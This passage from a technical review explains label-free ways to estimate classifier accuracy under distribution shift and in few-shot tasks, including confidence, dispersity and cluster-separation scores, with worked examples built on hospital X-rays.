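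Confident mistakes spread over many classes are also a problem for the nuclear norm. The 2023 study reports that classifiers often make confident mistakes on ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects taken from unusual angles. The main text describes ObjectNet as very close to the fitted line, but the appendix says the dataset is always off the line, likely because of these mistakes.

### MaNo and the scores before softmax

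In *MANO*, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) start from the logits, the raw scores before softmax. In a linear output layer, the size of the logit for class $k$ is proportional to the distance between the image's feature vector and a boundary for that class. They assume that good boundaries pass through regions with few examples (low-density separation), so an image far from the boundaries is more likely to be classified correctly.

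A shift adds errors to the raw scores, and the exponential in softmax magnifies them. When a network isn't very confident on a dataset as a whole, Xie and colleagues therefore replace $e^z$ with the start of its series expansion, $1 + z + z^2/2$, before dividing by the sum. Scores of 8, 4 and 0 give a largest probability of 0.98 under softmax but 0.75 under this rule. (The replacement has an odd side effect, because it rises again for scores below −1. A score of −4 gets the same weight as a score of 2.)

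The rule uses ordinary softmax if the average of $-\ln p_{ij}$ over all images $i$ and classes $j$ exceeds 5, which indicates a confident network. MaNo then summarises the resulting matrix $Q$ as

$$\text{MaNo} = \left(\frac{1}{MK}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{K} Q_{ij}^4\right)^{1/4}.$$

MaNo doesn't measure dispersity, even though it is a matrix norm. Each row contributes separately, and a row of (1, 0) contributes as much as a row of (0, 1). With those rows in $Q$, MaNo is 0.84 for both fully confident matrices in the four-example table. Xie and colleagues prove that the score depends only on the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. They also accept that no normalisation can fix a classifier that is confident and mostly wrong, like the one with the dark X-rays.

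Even so, MaNo did better than the nuclear norm in many of their tests. They trained three ResNets and compared MaNo with eleven other methods. On artificially corrupted images, MaNo and the nuclear norm were nearly tied. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, MaNo's average $R^2$ was 0.891 and the nuclear norm's was 0.609. On Office-Home, which contains images of everyday objects in four styles, the figures were 0.854 and 0.730.

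Much of the gain on PACS came from the new normalisation. With ResNet18, one of the three networks, replacing softmax raised MaNo's $R^2$ from 0.541 to 0.827 and the nuclear norm's from 0.609 to 0.851, slightly above MaNo's. The results also depend heavily on the threshold. Of the six values Xie and colleagues tried, only 5 worked well on both PACS and Office-Home. They call the selection rule somewhat heuristic and expect it may need changing for other data or for problems with very many classes.

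### A harder test

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten scores on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It ranked the models on each dataset, mostly across different architectures. Averaged over the 29 datasets, the Spearman correlation with accuracy was 0.46 for the nuclear norm, 0.34 for MaNo and 0.68 for ATC. The correlation exceeded 0.7, the paper's threshold for an effective score, on seven datasets for the nuclear norm, four for MaNo and 19 for ATC.

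These results are much weaker than the earlier ones. Yu and colleagues point out that many earlier correlations close to 1 came from models with the same architecture, and that artificial corruptions, the most common test, are also the easiest. But on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ImageNet-style photographs, the nuclear norm had a rank correlation of 0.26 in their study and 0.94 in the 2025 study by Deng and colleagues, even though both studies mixed architectures.

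The two studies used different collections of models, which could matter because models differ in confidence. In the four-example table, a classifier with confidence 0.9 scores 0.90 and one with confidence 1 scores 1.00, even if both are always right. A collection that includes accurate but less confident models would therefore be harder to rank. Neither study tests this explanation.

### When the true classes are uneven

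Dispersity scores are highest when predictions are evenly spread across classes, which makes sense only if the true classes are roughly balanced. The classifier that called 80% of the X-rays normal and put 10% in each of the other two classes was at most 53.3% accurate on a balanced folder. But if the hospital had 4,000 normal images, 500 with pneumonia and 500 with other diseases, a classifier with the same spread of predictions could be 100% accurate.

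When all predictions have a confidence of 1 and there are at least as many images as classes, the normalised nuclear norm is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sqrt{h_j}.$$

For shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, the score is 0.88. Both folders get this score because they have the same prediction matrix. If every patient in a folder were healthy, a perfect classifier would score only 0.58.

Three of the datasets in ODP-Bench are this extreme. One consists of chest X-rays of women who are ill, so every image has the same true class. A better classifier puts more of these images in that class, which makes its predictions less evenly spread across classes. Confidence optimal transport, a score that compares predictions with the class shares in the validation data, ranked the models in nearly the reverse order of their accuracy on the three datasets, with rank correlations of −0.79, −0.92 and −0.96.

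Mild class imbalance lowers the score only slightly because the formula is almost flat near equal class shares. With many classes whose sizes decline exponentially, a perfect and fully confident classifier scores 0.99 if the smallest class is 0.4 times the size of the largest. If the ratio is 0.1, it scores 0.95.

This fits the experiments by Deng and colleagues in 2023. They removed images from 19 corrupted versions of ImageNet so that class sizes declined exponentially, with ratios from 0.8 down to 0.1. The nuclear norm and mutual information still followed the line fitted to balanced data at ratios of 0.4 and above, but became unreliable at 0.2 and below, where ATC was more stable. In the 2025 version of the experiment, average confidence remained reliable at every ratio, while the scores based only on dispersity did poorly throughout. The 2025 study says that the nuclear norm assumes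 no particular class shares. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, and the 2023 study says that the score implicitly assumes no strong imbalance.

### Correcting for the class mix

In their 2023 study, Deng and colleagues tried a correction that estimates the class imbalance and divides the score by a smaller maximum. With 1,000 classes and an estimated imbalance ratio of 0.1, it replaces 1,000 with 928 in the normalisation, which raises the score by about 4%. The correction improved the fit on imbalanced ImageNet-C, but they chose its size by experiment and present it as a starting point. They also suggest comparing the predictions with the expected class shares instead of equal shares.

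Either remedy needs the true class shares. The 2023 study estimated them with the method of Lipton and colleagues, and newer estimators are more accurate. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu, 2025) reports up to 40% lower error than earlier methods on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with uneven classes, measured by KL divergence (how much two distributions differ). The method in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) works with any classifier that outputs probabilities and beat a standard alternative on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

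These estimators assume label shift, which is a serious problem here because dispersity is most useful when the images within each class have changed. If dark X-rays make the classifier call 80% of a balanced folder normal, a label-shift estimator may attribute the excess to healthier patients, and the corrected score would then hide the failure. Getting the class shares from another source, such as the hospital's diagnosis records, would be safer. If the records for another folder show 60% normal, 25% pneumonia and 15% other diseases, and the classifier again calls 80% normal, the bound from the start of this section limits its accuracy to 80%.

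*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) instead corrects confidence separately for each class. Classifiers trained on uneven data tend to be overconfident when predicting common classes and underconfident when predicting rare ones. The paper's tool, MOVAL, fits each class's parameters on labelled source data and combines several confidence scores. It reduced estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods on real-world classification tasks.

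MOVAL also estimates measures other than accuracy, such as sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the classifier detects. If 95% of the hospital's patients were healthy, the classifier that calls every X-ray normal would have 95% accuracy and zero sensitivity.

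## Why should well-separated clusters mean an accurate classifier?

Confidence and dispersity depend on a network's output class probabilities, while cluster-separation scores use the feature vectors from the layer before. These scores are based on the cluster assumption, which is that inputs in the same dense region usually belong to the same class, so the true class boundaries run through sparse regions. MaNo relies on much the same idea.

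Suppose the feature vectors of the hospital's 5,000 X-rays form three dense groups with few images in between. If the cluster assumption holds, each group is one class. A classifier whose boundaries run through the gaps gives every image in a group the same label, and if that label is correct, it classifies the whole group correctly. Without gaps, a boundary has to pass through a dense region, where a small error in its position misclassifies many images.

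A separation score can't confirm that the groups match the true classes, or that the classifier gives each group the right label.

### Three formulas

Let $\mu_j$ be the centre of group $j$ (the average of its feature vectors) and $s_j$ its spread, the average distance from its members to the centre. With $k$ groups, the Davies-Bouldin index is

$$\text{DB} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{l \neq j}\frac{s_j + s_l}{\lVert \mu_j - \mu_l \rVert}.$$

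For each pair of groups, the formula divides the sum of their spreads by the distance between their centres. It then averages each group's highest ratio. Two groups of spread 1 with centres 4 apart have a ratio of (1 + 1)/4, or 0.5. With centres 8 apart, the ratio is 0.25. If three such groups have centres on a line at 0, 4 and 12, their highest ratios are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and the index is 0.42.

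The silhouette score starts from single images. Let $a_i$ be the average distance from image $i$ to the others in its group, and $b_i$ the average distance to the images in the nearest other group. The silhouette of image $i$ is

$$\frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)},$$

and the score is the average over all images. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that images are typically closer to another group than to their own.

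The Calinski-Harabasz index uses squared distances. If group $j$ has $n_j$ of the $M$ images and $\mu$ is the average of all the feature vectors,

$$\text{CH} = \frac{\sum_j n_j \lVert \mu_j - \mu \rVert^2 / (k-1)}{\sum_j \sum_{i \in j} \lVert z_i - \mu_j \rVert^2 / (M-k)},$$

where $z_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$.

The table shows all three applied to 100 images on a line. Each group has 50 images, half of them one unit to the left of its centre and half one unit to the right.

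| Score | Better if | Centres 4 apart | Centres 8 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies-Bouldin | lower | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Silhouette | higher | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Calinski-Harabasz | higher | 392 | 1,568 |

With 1,000 images in the same positions, the Calinski-Harabasz index for the closer pair would be 3,992 instead of 392, so it can't be used to compare folders of different sizes. The other two scores would hardly change.

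### Where the groups come from

The formulas apply to images that have already been grouped. The developer can group the training images by their true labels. The new hospital's images have no true labels, so the developer can group them by the classifier's predicted labels or with a clustering algorithm such as k-means. K-means starts with $k$ centres, assigns each feature vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

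Separation can be a weak guide to accuracy even when it is measured with true labels. In *Efficient Image Dataset Classification Difficulty Estimation for Predicting Deep-Learning Accuracy*, Scheidegger, Istrate and colleagues (2018) computed silhouette scores by true class for thirteen image datasets and compared them with the accuracy of a standard network trained on each. The best version of the score had an $R^2$ of 0.31. Measuring how well k-means clusters matched the true labels predicted accuracy no better, while the accuracy of a small, quickly trained network had an $R^2$ of at least 0.88. However, they measured distances between the images themselves, or between feature vectors from a general-purpose network, whereas the scores in this section use the feature vectors of the classifier being assessed.

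Another problem is that grouping by predicted labels or by k-means produces groups even where there are no gaps. In the example with centres 4 apart, the images are evenly spaced at −1, 1, 3 and 5, yet the Davies-Bouldin index is 0.5. The index is also 0.5 if you spread images uniformly along a line and cut it in the middle.

### ClassSS, ClassAMI and soft neighbourhood density

*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) describes three label-free scores based on clusters. One of these, ClassSS, is the silhouette score of the target feature vectors after k-means. It ignores the classifier's predictions, so two classifiers with the same feature vectors but different output layers always get the same value.

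ClassAMI, which Musgrave and colleagues introduced to deal with this, measures how well the k-means clusters agree with the predicted labels. It uses adjusted mutual information. If $I$ is the mutual information between the two groupings (how much knowing an image's cluster tells you about its predicted label), $H_1$ and $H_2$ are their entropies, and $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is the mutual information expected by chance, a common version is

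$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - \mathbb{E}[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}(H_1 + H_2) - \mathbb{E}[I]}.$$

It is 1 if the two groupings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For example, it is 0.53 if there are two clusters of 50 images and the predictions match the clusters on 45 images in each.

Soft neighbourhood density doesn't form groups at all. It scales each feature vector $f_i$ to length 1 and turns the similarities between image $i$ and all the other images into weights that add up to one:

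$$q_{ij} = \frac{e^{f_i \cdot f_j/\tau}}{\sum_{l \neq i} e^{f_i \cdot f_l/\tau}}$$

The score is the entropy of these weights, $-\sum_{j \neq i} q_{ij}\ln q_{ij}$, averaged over the images. The temperature $\tau$ is a small number that makes the weights favour close neighbours. An image with $n$ equally close neighbours, and all other images far away, has an entropy of about $\ln n$. A high score means images typically have many close neighbours, as they would in dense clusters. For 100 images in two tight clusters of 50, each image has 49 close neighbours and the score is $\ln 49$, or 3.89.

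### Swapping two class names

Suppose the X-rays form two perfectly separated clusters, one of healthy patients and one of ill patients, and the classifier labels every image correctly. If the developer swaps the names of its two outputs, its accuracy falls from 100% to 0, but the feature vectors and groups stay the same. The Davies-Bouldin index, silhouette score and Calinski-Harabasz index therefore don't change, whichever way the developer formed the groups. Soft neighbourhood density doesn't change either, and ClassAMI is still 1 because it compares groupings regardless of their names.

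With three equally common classes, there are six ways to assign the class names to three perfect clusters. One gives an accuracy of 100%, three give 33% and two give 0%, so the average is 33%, the same as guessing. With $K$ classes the average is $1/K$. Separation can show how the images divide into groups, but matching those groups to classes requires other information.

Clustering researchers avoid this problem by using the true labels to match clusters to classes before they measure accuracy. For example, in *Breaking the Reclustering Barrier in Centroid-based Deep Clustering*, Miklautz, Klein and colleagues (2024) choose the matching that gives the highest accuracy. By that measure, the classifier with swapped outputs is 100% accurate.

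A trained classifier has learned the class names from labelled source data, so a complete swap is unlikely on similar images. A shift can still move a whole cluster across a boundary. For example, a new scanner might change the images so that the pneumonia cluster lands in the region the classifier labels "other disease". If the classes are equal in size, accuracy falls to 67%, but ClassSS may barely change because the clusters can be as compact and as far apart as before. ClassAMI would fall to about 0.73, because two clusters now get the same label. If the cluster of other diseases also moved into the pneumonia region, ClassAMI would return to 1 and accuracy would be 33%.

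In few-shot tasks the naming problem is much smaller, since each class comes with a few labelled examples.

### Clusters that are not classes

If a network gives all 100 images nearly the same feature vector, every image has 99 close neighbours. Soft neighbourhood density then rises from 3.89 to $\ln 99$, or 4.60, although the classifier will usually assign all the images to one class and get only half right. Musgrave and colleagues give this as the main caveat about the score. The silhouette and Davies-Bouldin formulas need at least two groups, so they can't be applied to the predicted labels in this case. K-means would still divide the images into as many clusters as the developer asked for.

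Clusters can also reflect something other than the class. X-rays from a portable machine and a fixed one may form two compact clusters, each containing both healthy and ill patients. ClassSS would then be high. A classifier that had learned to recognise the machine would also have a high ClassAMI, but its accuracy might be no better than guessing.

The number of clusters matters too. Suppose a folder contains equal numbers of frontal views of healthy patients, side views of healthy patients, images showing pneumonia and images showing other diseases. The two healthy views are far apart in feature space, while the two disease groups are close together. The developer sets $k = 3$ because there are three classes (normal, pneumonia and other disease), but k-means separates the two healthy views and merges the two disease groups. A perfect classifier then has a ClassAMI of 0.67. A classifier that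 labels the frontal views normal, the side views pneumonia and everything else "other disease" has a ClassAMI of 1 but an accuracy of only 50%.

Musgrave and colleagues show a failure of ClassSS on Office-Home, the collection of everyday objects in four styles. They trained networks to adapt from art to real photographs and saved many versions along the way. Versions with a higher ClassSS tended to be more accurate (the Spearman correlation was 0.585), but the least accurate ones had the highest scores, so a developer who picked the highest score would have chosen one of the worst versions.

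### When training makes clusters tight

Miklautz and colleagues found a similar reversal in deep clustering, where a network learns feature vectors and clusters at the same time, without labels. One such method, DCN, penalises the squared distance between each feature vector and the centre of its assigned cluster. Their modification partly resets the network's weights at regular intervals and then runs k-means again, so that wrongly assigned images can move to another cluster.

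The modification raised DCN's accuracy from 54.7% to 65.9% on images of five kinds of German traffic sign, in runs that started from a pretrained network. Miklautz and colleagues found that the original, less accurate method had the higher silhouette score on these signs when they used predicted labels, but the modified method had the higher score when they used true labels. Both methods scored high with predicted labels and lower with true ones.

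DCN's training explains much of this. If it puts two kinds of sign in one cluster early on, the penalty pulls them together, and the resulting compact cluster gets a high silhouette score with predicted labels. On handwritten digits, the modified method was more accurate from the first reset, but its silhouette score with predicted labels was substantially higher only after about 250 epochs.

These are clustering methods, whereas an ordinary classifier learns from labels. But the same problem could arise with any training method that rewards compact clusters on unlabelled images. Some methods for adapting a classifier to a new hospital reward compact clusters in this way.

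### A bound on few-shot error

The best theoretical support for separation comes from few-shot learning. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, define the class-distance normalised variance of two classes as

$$V = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the true class means and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the average squared distances of each class's feature vectors from its mean. For the two groups on a line, $V$ is 1/16 with centres 4 apart and 1/64 with centres 8 apart. (Other papers leave out the 2 or use only one class's variance, so their values aren't directly comparable.)

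A nearest-mean classifier assigns each image to the class whose mean is closest to the image's feature vector. If the two means are known and $d$ apart, the classifier mislabels an image of class 1 only if its feature vector is at least $d/2$ from the class 1 mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most $v_1/(d/2)^2 = 4v_1/d^2$. Averaging over the two classes gives an error of at most $4V$.

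In a few-shot task, the classifier has to estimate the means from $n$ labelled examples per class, which adds error. With $k$ classes, an image can also be confused with any of $k-1$ others. Galanti and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most

$$16\,(k-1)\,V\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

where $V$ is now the value expected for a random pair of classes. With five classes and five examples of each, the bound is $76.8V$. To guarantee an error below 20%, $V$ must be below 0.0026, so the means must be almost 20 spreads apart. If the feature vectors spread equally in all directions, the 1 in the bracket becomes $1/p$, where $p$ is the number of features. With 256 features, about 8 spreads are enough.

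The bound guarantees a low error when $V$ is small, but the error can also be low when $V$ is large. In *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), the same three researchers point out that the expected $V$ can even be infinite when the error is small, because a few pairs of nearly identical classes dominate the average. Suppose $V$ is 0.001 for 99 of every 100 pairs and 50 for the remaining one. The average is then about 0.5, which makes the bound useless. But the average error on two-class tasks with five examples per class is at most about 2.4%, even if the classifier guesses on the difficult pair.

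Their newer bound uses $V$ computed on the labelled training classes, plus terms that shrink as the numbers of classes and images grow. They call it a proof of concept and say that such bounds are typically loose.

Both bounds define $V$ using the true classes, and the classifier learns the class names from labelled examples. The bounds therefore support using separation between true classes to estimate accuracy. They apply to clusters found by k-means only if those clusters match the classes.

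### Spread that doesn't cause errors

Feature vectors can vary in many directions that have no effect on the decision between two classes. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, therefore measure spread only along the line between the two class means. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of class 1 along that line, their directional variance is

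$$\tilde{V} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2}.$$

Suppose there are 100 features, each class has a variance of 1 in every direction, and the class means are 8 apart. The average distance from an image to its class mean is about 10, so the Davies-Bouldin index is about 2.5, which looks like poor separation, and $V$ is 1.56. But $\tilde{V}$ is only 1/64. If the means are known, the error is at most $4\tilde{V}$, or 6.25%, and if the spread also follows a bell curve, the error is about 0.003%. Luthra and colleagues show that no bound based only on means and variances can improve on the factor of 4.

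The difference matters most for self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled data and are not directly trained to make classes compact. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that one form of self-supervised training lowered $V$ only modestly but cut the directional variance roughly tenfold. Even with a million labelled examples per class, that paper's bound for pairs of classes guaranteed only that the error would be at most 25%. Luthra and colleagues report that their sharper bound closely follows the measured few-shot error at realistic numbers of examples, across several kinds of self-supervised training.

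Directional variance can't serve as a proxy for accuracy when there are no labels, because finding the line between two class means requires them. But it does show that a classifier can be highly accurate even when its clusters are poorly separated by the usual formulas.

### Neural collapse

Training on labels can produce extremely well-separated clusters. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described what happens when a network keeps training after it has classified all its training images correctly. The feature vectors of each class concentrate around the class mean, and the means move towards equal distances from one another. The output layer comes to behave like a classifier that picks the nearest class mean. Papyan, Han and Donoho called this neural collapse and also saw test accuracy improve during this phase, as *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*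 (2023) notes.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) argue in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that tight clusters on the training data do not indicate an accurate classifier. A network could collapse its training images into perfectly tight clusters and still label new images at random, much like the memorising classifiers with near-zero training loss.

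They distinguish two kinds of collapse on test data. In strong collapse, every test image lands on the point for its correct class. This would guarantee high accuracy, but it is not realistic because it would have to happen even for a network trained on ten images. In weak collapse, every test image lands on one of the $k$ points, though possibly the wrong one. A network can show weak collapse and still classify at random, which is a more general version of the label swap.

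Hui and colleagues trained several standard networks on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. The spread within classes, relative to the distance between them, became very small on most of the training sets but remained much larger on all the test sets. They measured weak collapse by running k-means on the test images, which in effect gives a separation score that needs no labels. That score didn't approach zero either.

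Training and test separation could even move in opposite directions. As they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, training clusters became looser, while test clusters became tighter and accuracy improved. This may partly be because they stopped training after a finite time. With unlimited training, they expect all the training clusters to collapse completely, which would make training separation useless for comparing the networks.

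Galanti and colleagues had reported that collapse does extend to test images and even to new classes. The disagreement is mostly about the word. They found that $V$ falls on new data during training, whereas Hui and colleagues reserve "collapse" for a spread that goes to zero however small the training set. A proxy doesn't need the spread to reach zero, only to be lower when accuracy is higher. The two studies also agree that training clusters are a poor guide to new tasks:

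- Hui and colleagues trained networks to tell animals from objects, then retrained them to recognise eight specific classes. Versions with tighter clusters in the first task were less accurate in the second. In the extreme case, all the animals would share one feature vector, and without retraining the network no classifier could tell a cat from a horse.
- Galanti and colleagues trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes. Those trained on fewer classes tended to have tighter clusters for these classes, but looser clusters for new classes and lower few-shot accuracy.

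### Separation under a shift

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, tested separation on the shifted images themselves. They group these images by predicted label and compute what they call the Dispersion Score:

$$\ln \frac{\sum_j m_j \lVert \tilde{\mu}_j - \bar{\mu} \rVert^2}{k-1},$$

where $m_j$ is the number of images in group $j$, $\tilde{\mu}_j$ its centre and $\bar{\mu}$ the centre of all the images. This is the logarithm of the top half of the Calinski-Harabasz index. The bottom half, the spread within groups, is missing because Xie and colleagues found that it didn't track accuracy on shifted data, while the distance between groups did.

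That is surprising, since compactness is half of the usual argument for separation. Corruption may squeeze all the feature vectors together, so that the groups become more compact even as their centres get closer and the images become harder to tell apart. Halving all distances leaves the Davies-Bouldin, silhouette and Calinski-Harabasz scores unchanged, but lowers the Dispersion Score by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

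On corrupted versions of TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the Dispersion Score had an $R^2$ of 0.970 with accuracy, compared with 0.847 for earlier methods that need no extra training. It also did better than a measure of how far the shifted data are from the training data. Xie and colleagues show why such distances can fail with two corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. Both were almost equally far from the training images (223.4 and 224.0), but the classifier's accuracy was 61% on one and 47% on the other.

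Their theory is weaker than these results. It gives an upper bound on the Bayes error, which is the error of the best possible classifier for the given feature vectors. For two equally common classes, the bound is $2/(4 + \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ measures the distance between the classes, so it is 25% for $\Delta = 4$ and 10% for $\Delta = 16$. But the classifier in use may not be the best one, and swapping its two output labels can change its accuracy without changing the bound. One of the distances they suggest for $\Delta$ also accounts for the spread within classes, which the Dispersion Score leaves out.

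The score depends on scale, which limits what a developer can compare. Doubling the number of images adds $\ln 2$ to the score, even if the new images are copies of the old ones. This did not affect these experiments, because every corrupted test set had 10,000 images. But a hospital with 5,000 X-rays would score lower than an otherwise identical one with 10,000 unless the developer divided by the number of images. Two networks can also have feature vectors of different lengths for reasons unrelated to accuracy, so the score is better suited to comparing hospitals that use the same classifier than to choosing between classifiers.

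## How do the three proxies compare on the same few-shot tasks?

In 2020, Bontonou and colleagues compared training loss, confidence and the Davies-Bouldin index on thousands of small image classification tasks. Most of these tasks had five labelled examples of each of five classes, too few to easily spare any for a validation set. Setting aside one image per class would remove a fifth of the training data, and the five validation images would give only a very rough estimate of accuracy, with a standard error of 18 percentage points if the true accuracy were 80%.

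Researchers can still measure accuracy in few-shot experiments, because their datasets contain hundreds more labelled images of each class. They often tune their methods on those images too, which a developer with a real few-shot task can't do.

### How the experiment worked

The images came from two subsets of ImageNet. Mini-ImageNet has 600 images in each of 100 classes. A network learned to produce feature vectors from 64 of these classes, 16 more served to check it, and the last 20 supplied the few-shot tasks. Tiered-ImageNet is larger, with 351, 97 and 160 classes in the three groups, and its creators chose the groups to differ in meaning. A typical task worked as follows:

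1. The researchers drew five classes at random from the last group, and five images of each class as labelled examples.
2. The network, whose weights stayed fixed, turned every image into a feature vector, which they scaled to length 1.
3. They trained a logistic regression (a single softmax layer) on the 25 labelled vectors for 50 epochs.
4. They measured its accuracy on other images of the same five classes.

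They did this for 10,000 random tasks in each setting and computed the Pearson correlation between each proxy and accuracy, ignoring the sign.

The 10,000 tasks are not independent, since on mini-ImageNet they all draw on the same 20 classes and 12,000 images. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) warn in *Oops, I Sampled it Again* that the usual confidence intervals are misleading when few-shot tasks reuse images, because the intervals reflect the random choice of tasks but not the limited data. A correlation over 10,000 tasks can be very precise for these 20 classes and still differ for 20 others.

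### Why some tasks are harder

On mini-ImageNet, accuracy ranged from 55.6% to 98% across tasks with the same number of classes and examples. The standard deviation over random tasks was 5.85 points. It was 4.37 points on average when Bontonou and colleagues varied only the classes, and 2.02 when they varied only the labelled examples, so the choice of classes mattered more than the choice of examples. The effect of the examples may be even smaller than 2.02 points, because each run also drew a new test set of 250 images, and accuracy measured on that many images has a standard error of roughly 2 points.

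To find out which classes were hard to tell apart, the researchers linked images with similar feature vectors and divided the resulting network into closely connected communities. Two classes overlap if many communities contain images of both. Across 10,000 tasks, the total overlap between a task's classes had a correlation of 0.84 with the classifier's error.

Mammals overlapped with one another, for example, and images of electric guitars resembled five of the network's training classes, including stages and oboes. A second network with a different design, trained on the same 64 classes, gave almost the same pattern of overlaps (correlation 0.93). The difficulty therefore seems to depend heavily on which classes the network was trained on.

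The overlap score uses the true labels of all 600 images per class, so a developer with 25 labelled images couldn't compute it. But it shows that separation between the true classes is closely related to accuracy in these tasks. That separation is difficult to estimate from a few labelled images or from many unlabelled ones.

### The best proxy for each kind of data

When only the labelled examples were available, training loss had the highest correlation with accuracy in every experiment. Training lasted only 50 epochs, and Bontonou and colleagues expected the loss to fall more slowly on harder tasks. With unlimited training, the loss would approach zero on almost every task, because a linear classifier can usually fit 25 examples perfectly when each has hundreds of features. The proxy therefore partly measures training speed, like the summed training loss that Ru and colleagues used to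 compare architectures.

Training loss also did better than a separation score based on the labels. This score is the average cosine similarity between examples of the same class minus their similarity to the closest other class, averaged over classes.

In the second setting there were no labels at all, so there was no classifier whose accuracy they could predict. They ran k-means instead and measured how well its clusters matched the true classes, using the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The Rand index $R$ is the share of pairs of images on which two groupings agree, either by putting both images in the same group or by putting them in different groups. The adjusted version corrects for agreement by chance:

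$$\text{ARI} = \frac{R - \mathbb{E}[R]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[R]}$$

Suppose two classes have 50 images each, and each of two clusters has 40 images from one class and 10 from the other. The classes and clusters agree on 68% of image pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance, so the ARI is 0.35. Identical groupings have an ARI of 1.

The Davies-Bouldin index after k-means was the best proxy in this setting. Its correlation with the ARI reached 0.64 on mini-ImageNet and 0.72 on tiered-ImageNet. These figures are not correlations with a classifier's accuracy, because the ARI, like ClassAMI, ignores which cluster has which class name. The Davies-Bouldin index has an advantage here because it describes the same k-means clusters that the ARI evaluates.

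In the third setting, the developer has the labelled examples and the unlabelled images to be classified. The confidence score was the average of $-\ln p$ over the unlabelled images, where $p$ is the largest class probability. It had a higher correlation with accuracy than any other proxy.

| Data available | What the proxies had to predict | Best proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Accuracy of logistic regression on new images | Training loss |
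| Unlabelled images | ARI of k-means clusters | Davies-Bouldin index |
| Both | Accuracy of logistic regression on the unlabelled images | Confidence |

Only the last setting allows a direct comparison of all three proxies. Confidence has an advantage there because it is the only one that uses both the labels and the unlabelled images.

The classifiers in the first and last rows are also slightly different. When unlabelled images were available, the researchers mixed each feature vector with those of similar images, keeping up to 15 neighbours. This mixing can pull the images of a class together before they reach the classifier or k-means, and it made training loss a better proxy in tasks with very few labelled examples.

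### More examples, more classes and uneven classes

Training loss became a better proxy as the number of labelled examples per class increased. It was much less informative with only one example per class, because a single image doesn't show how varied its class is. The Davies-Bouldin index can't be used on five labelled images from five classes, because each cluster then has one image and zero spread, which makes the index always zero.

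Adding classes lowered the correlation for training loss on mini-ImageNet, but not on tiered-ImageNet. It also lowered the correlation between the Davies-Bouldin index and the ARI. Confidence was less sensitive to the number of classes and examples.

Adding unlabelled images improved the correlation with accuracy up to about 15 images per class for confidence and about 20 for the Davies-Bouldin index. Part of the improvement for confidence comes from measuring accuracy more precisely. With three unlabelled images in each of five classes, one mistake changes the accuracy by almost 7 points, so no proxy could track it closely.

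Bontonou and colleagues also made the class sizes in the unlabelled data uneven. In two-class tasks, the correlation between the Davies-Bouldin index and the accuracy of logistic regression fell to zero as one class came to dominate, while the correlation between confidence and accuracy stayed roughly constant. K-means tends to split a large group in two, so its clusters may no longer correspond to the classes. The classifier avoids this problem because it has labelled examples of both classes.

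However, the index stayed correlated with the ARI, so a developer who looked only at that correlation would have concluded that the index still worked, even though it no longer contained any information about the classifier's accuracy. Training loss also became less useful, probably because the labelled examples were still balanced across classes while most of the images used to measure accuracy came from one class.

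### Thresholds that did not transfer

A developer may want to know whether a task is too hard for the classifier. Bontonou and colleagues called a task hard if its accuracy on the task was below 80%. They divided the 20 mini-ImageNet classes into two sets of ten and generated 10,000 tasks from each. On the first set, they chose a threshold for each proxy that detected 81% of the hard tasks. They then applied the same thresholds to the second set.

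| Proxy | Hard tasks flagged, first set | Easy tasks flagged, first set | Hard tasks flagged, second set | Easy tasks flagged, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 81% | 29% | 45% | 14% |
| Davies-Bouldin index | 81% | 30% | 95% | 64% |
| Confidence | 81% | 16% | 76% | 18% |

The preprint gives the last two figures for confidence in the opposite order, with the threshold flagging 18% of hard tasks and 76% of easy ones. These two figures are almost certainly swapped, because the preprint also describes the rates as similar on the two sets and concludes that the threshold generalises.

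On the new classes, the threshold for training loss missed more than half of the hard tasks, and the one for the Davies-Bouldin index flagged most of the easy ones as hard. A reviewer of the journal version, *Predicting the Generalization Ability of a Few-Shot Classifier* (2021), asked whether this wasn't a major negative result that belonged in the conclusions. It is a serious problem for using these proxies, because a developer with a new few-shot task usually has to take the threshold from other classes.

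Confidence may have transferred better because a roughly calibrated classifier's average confidence is close to its accuracy, whatever the classes are. Training loss and the Davies-Bouldin index have no such fixed relation to accuracy, so predicting accuracy from either one requires first fitting a relation on tasks with known labels.

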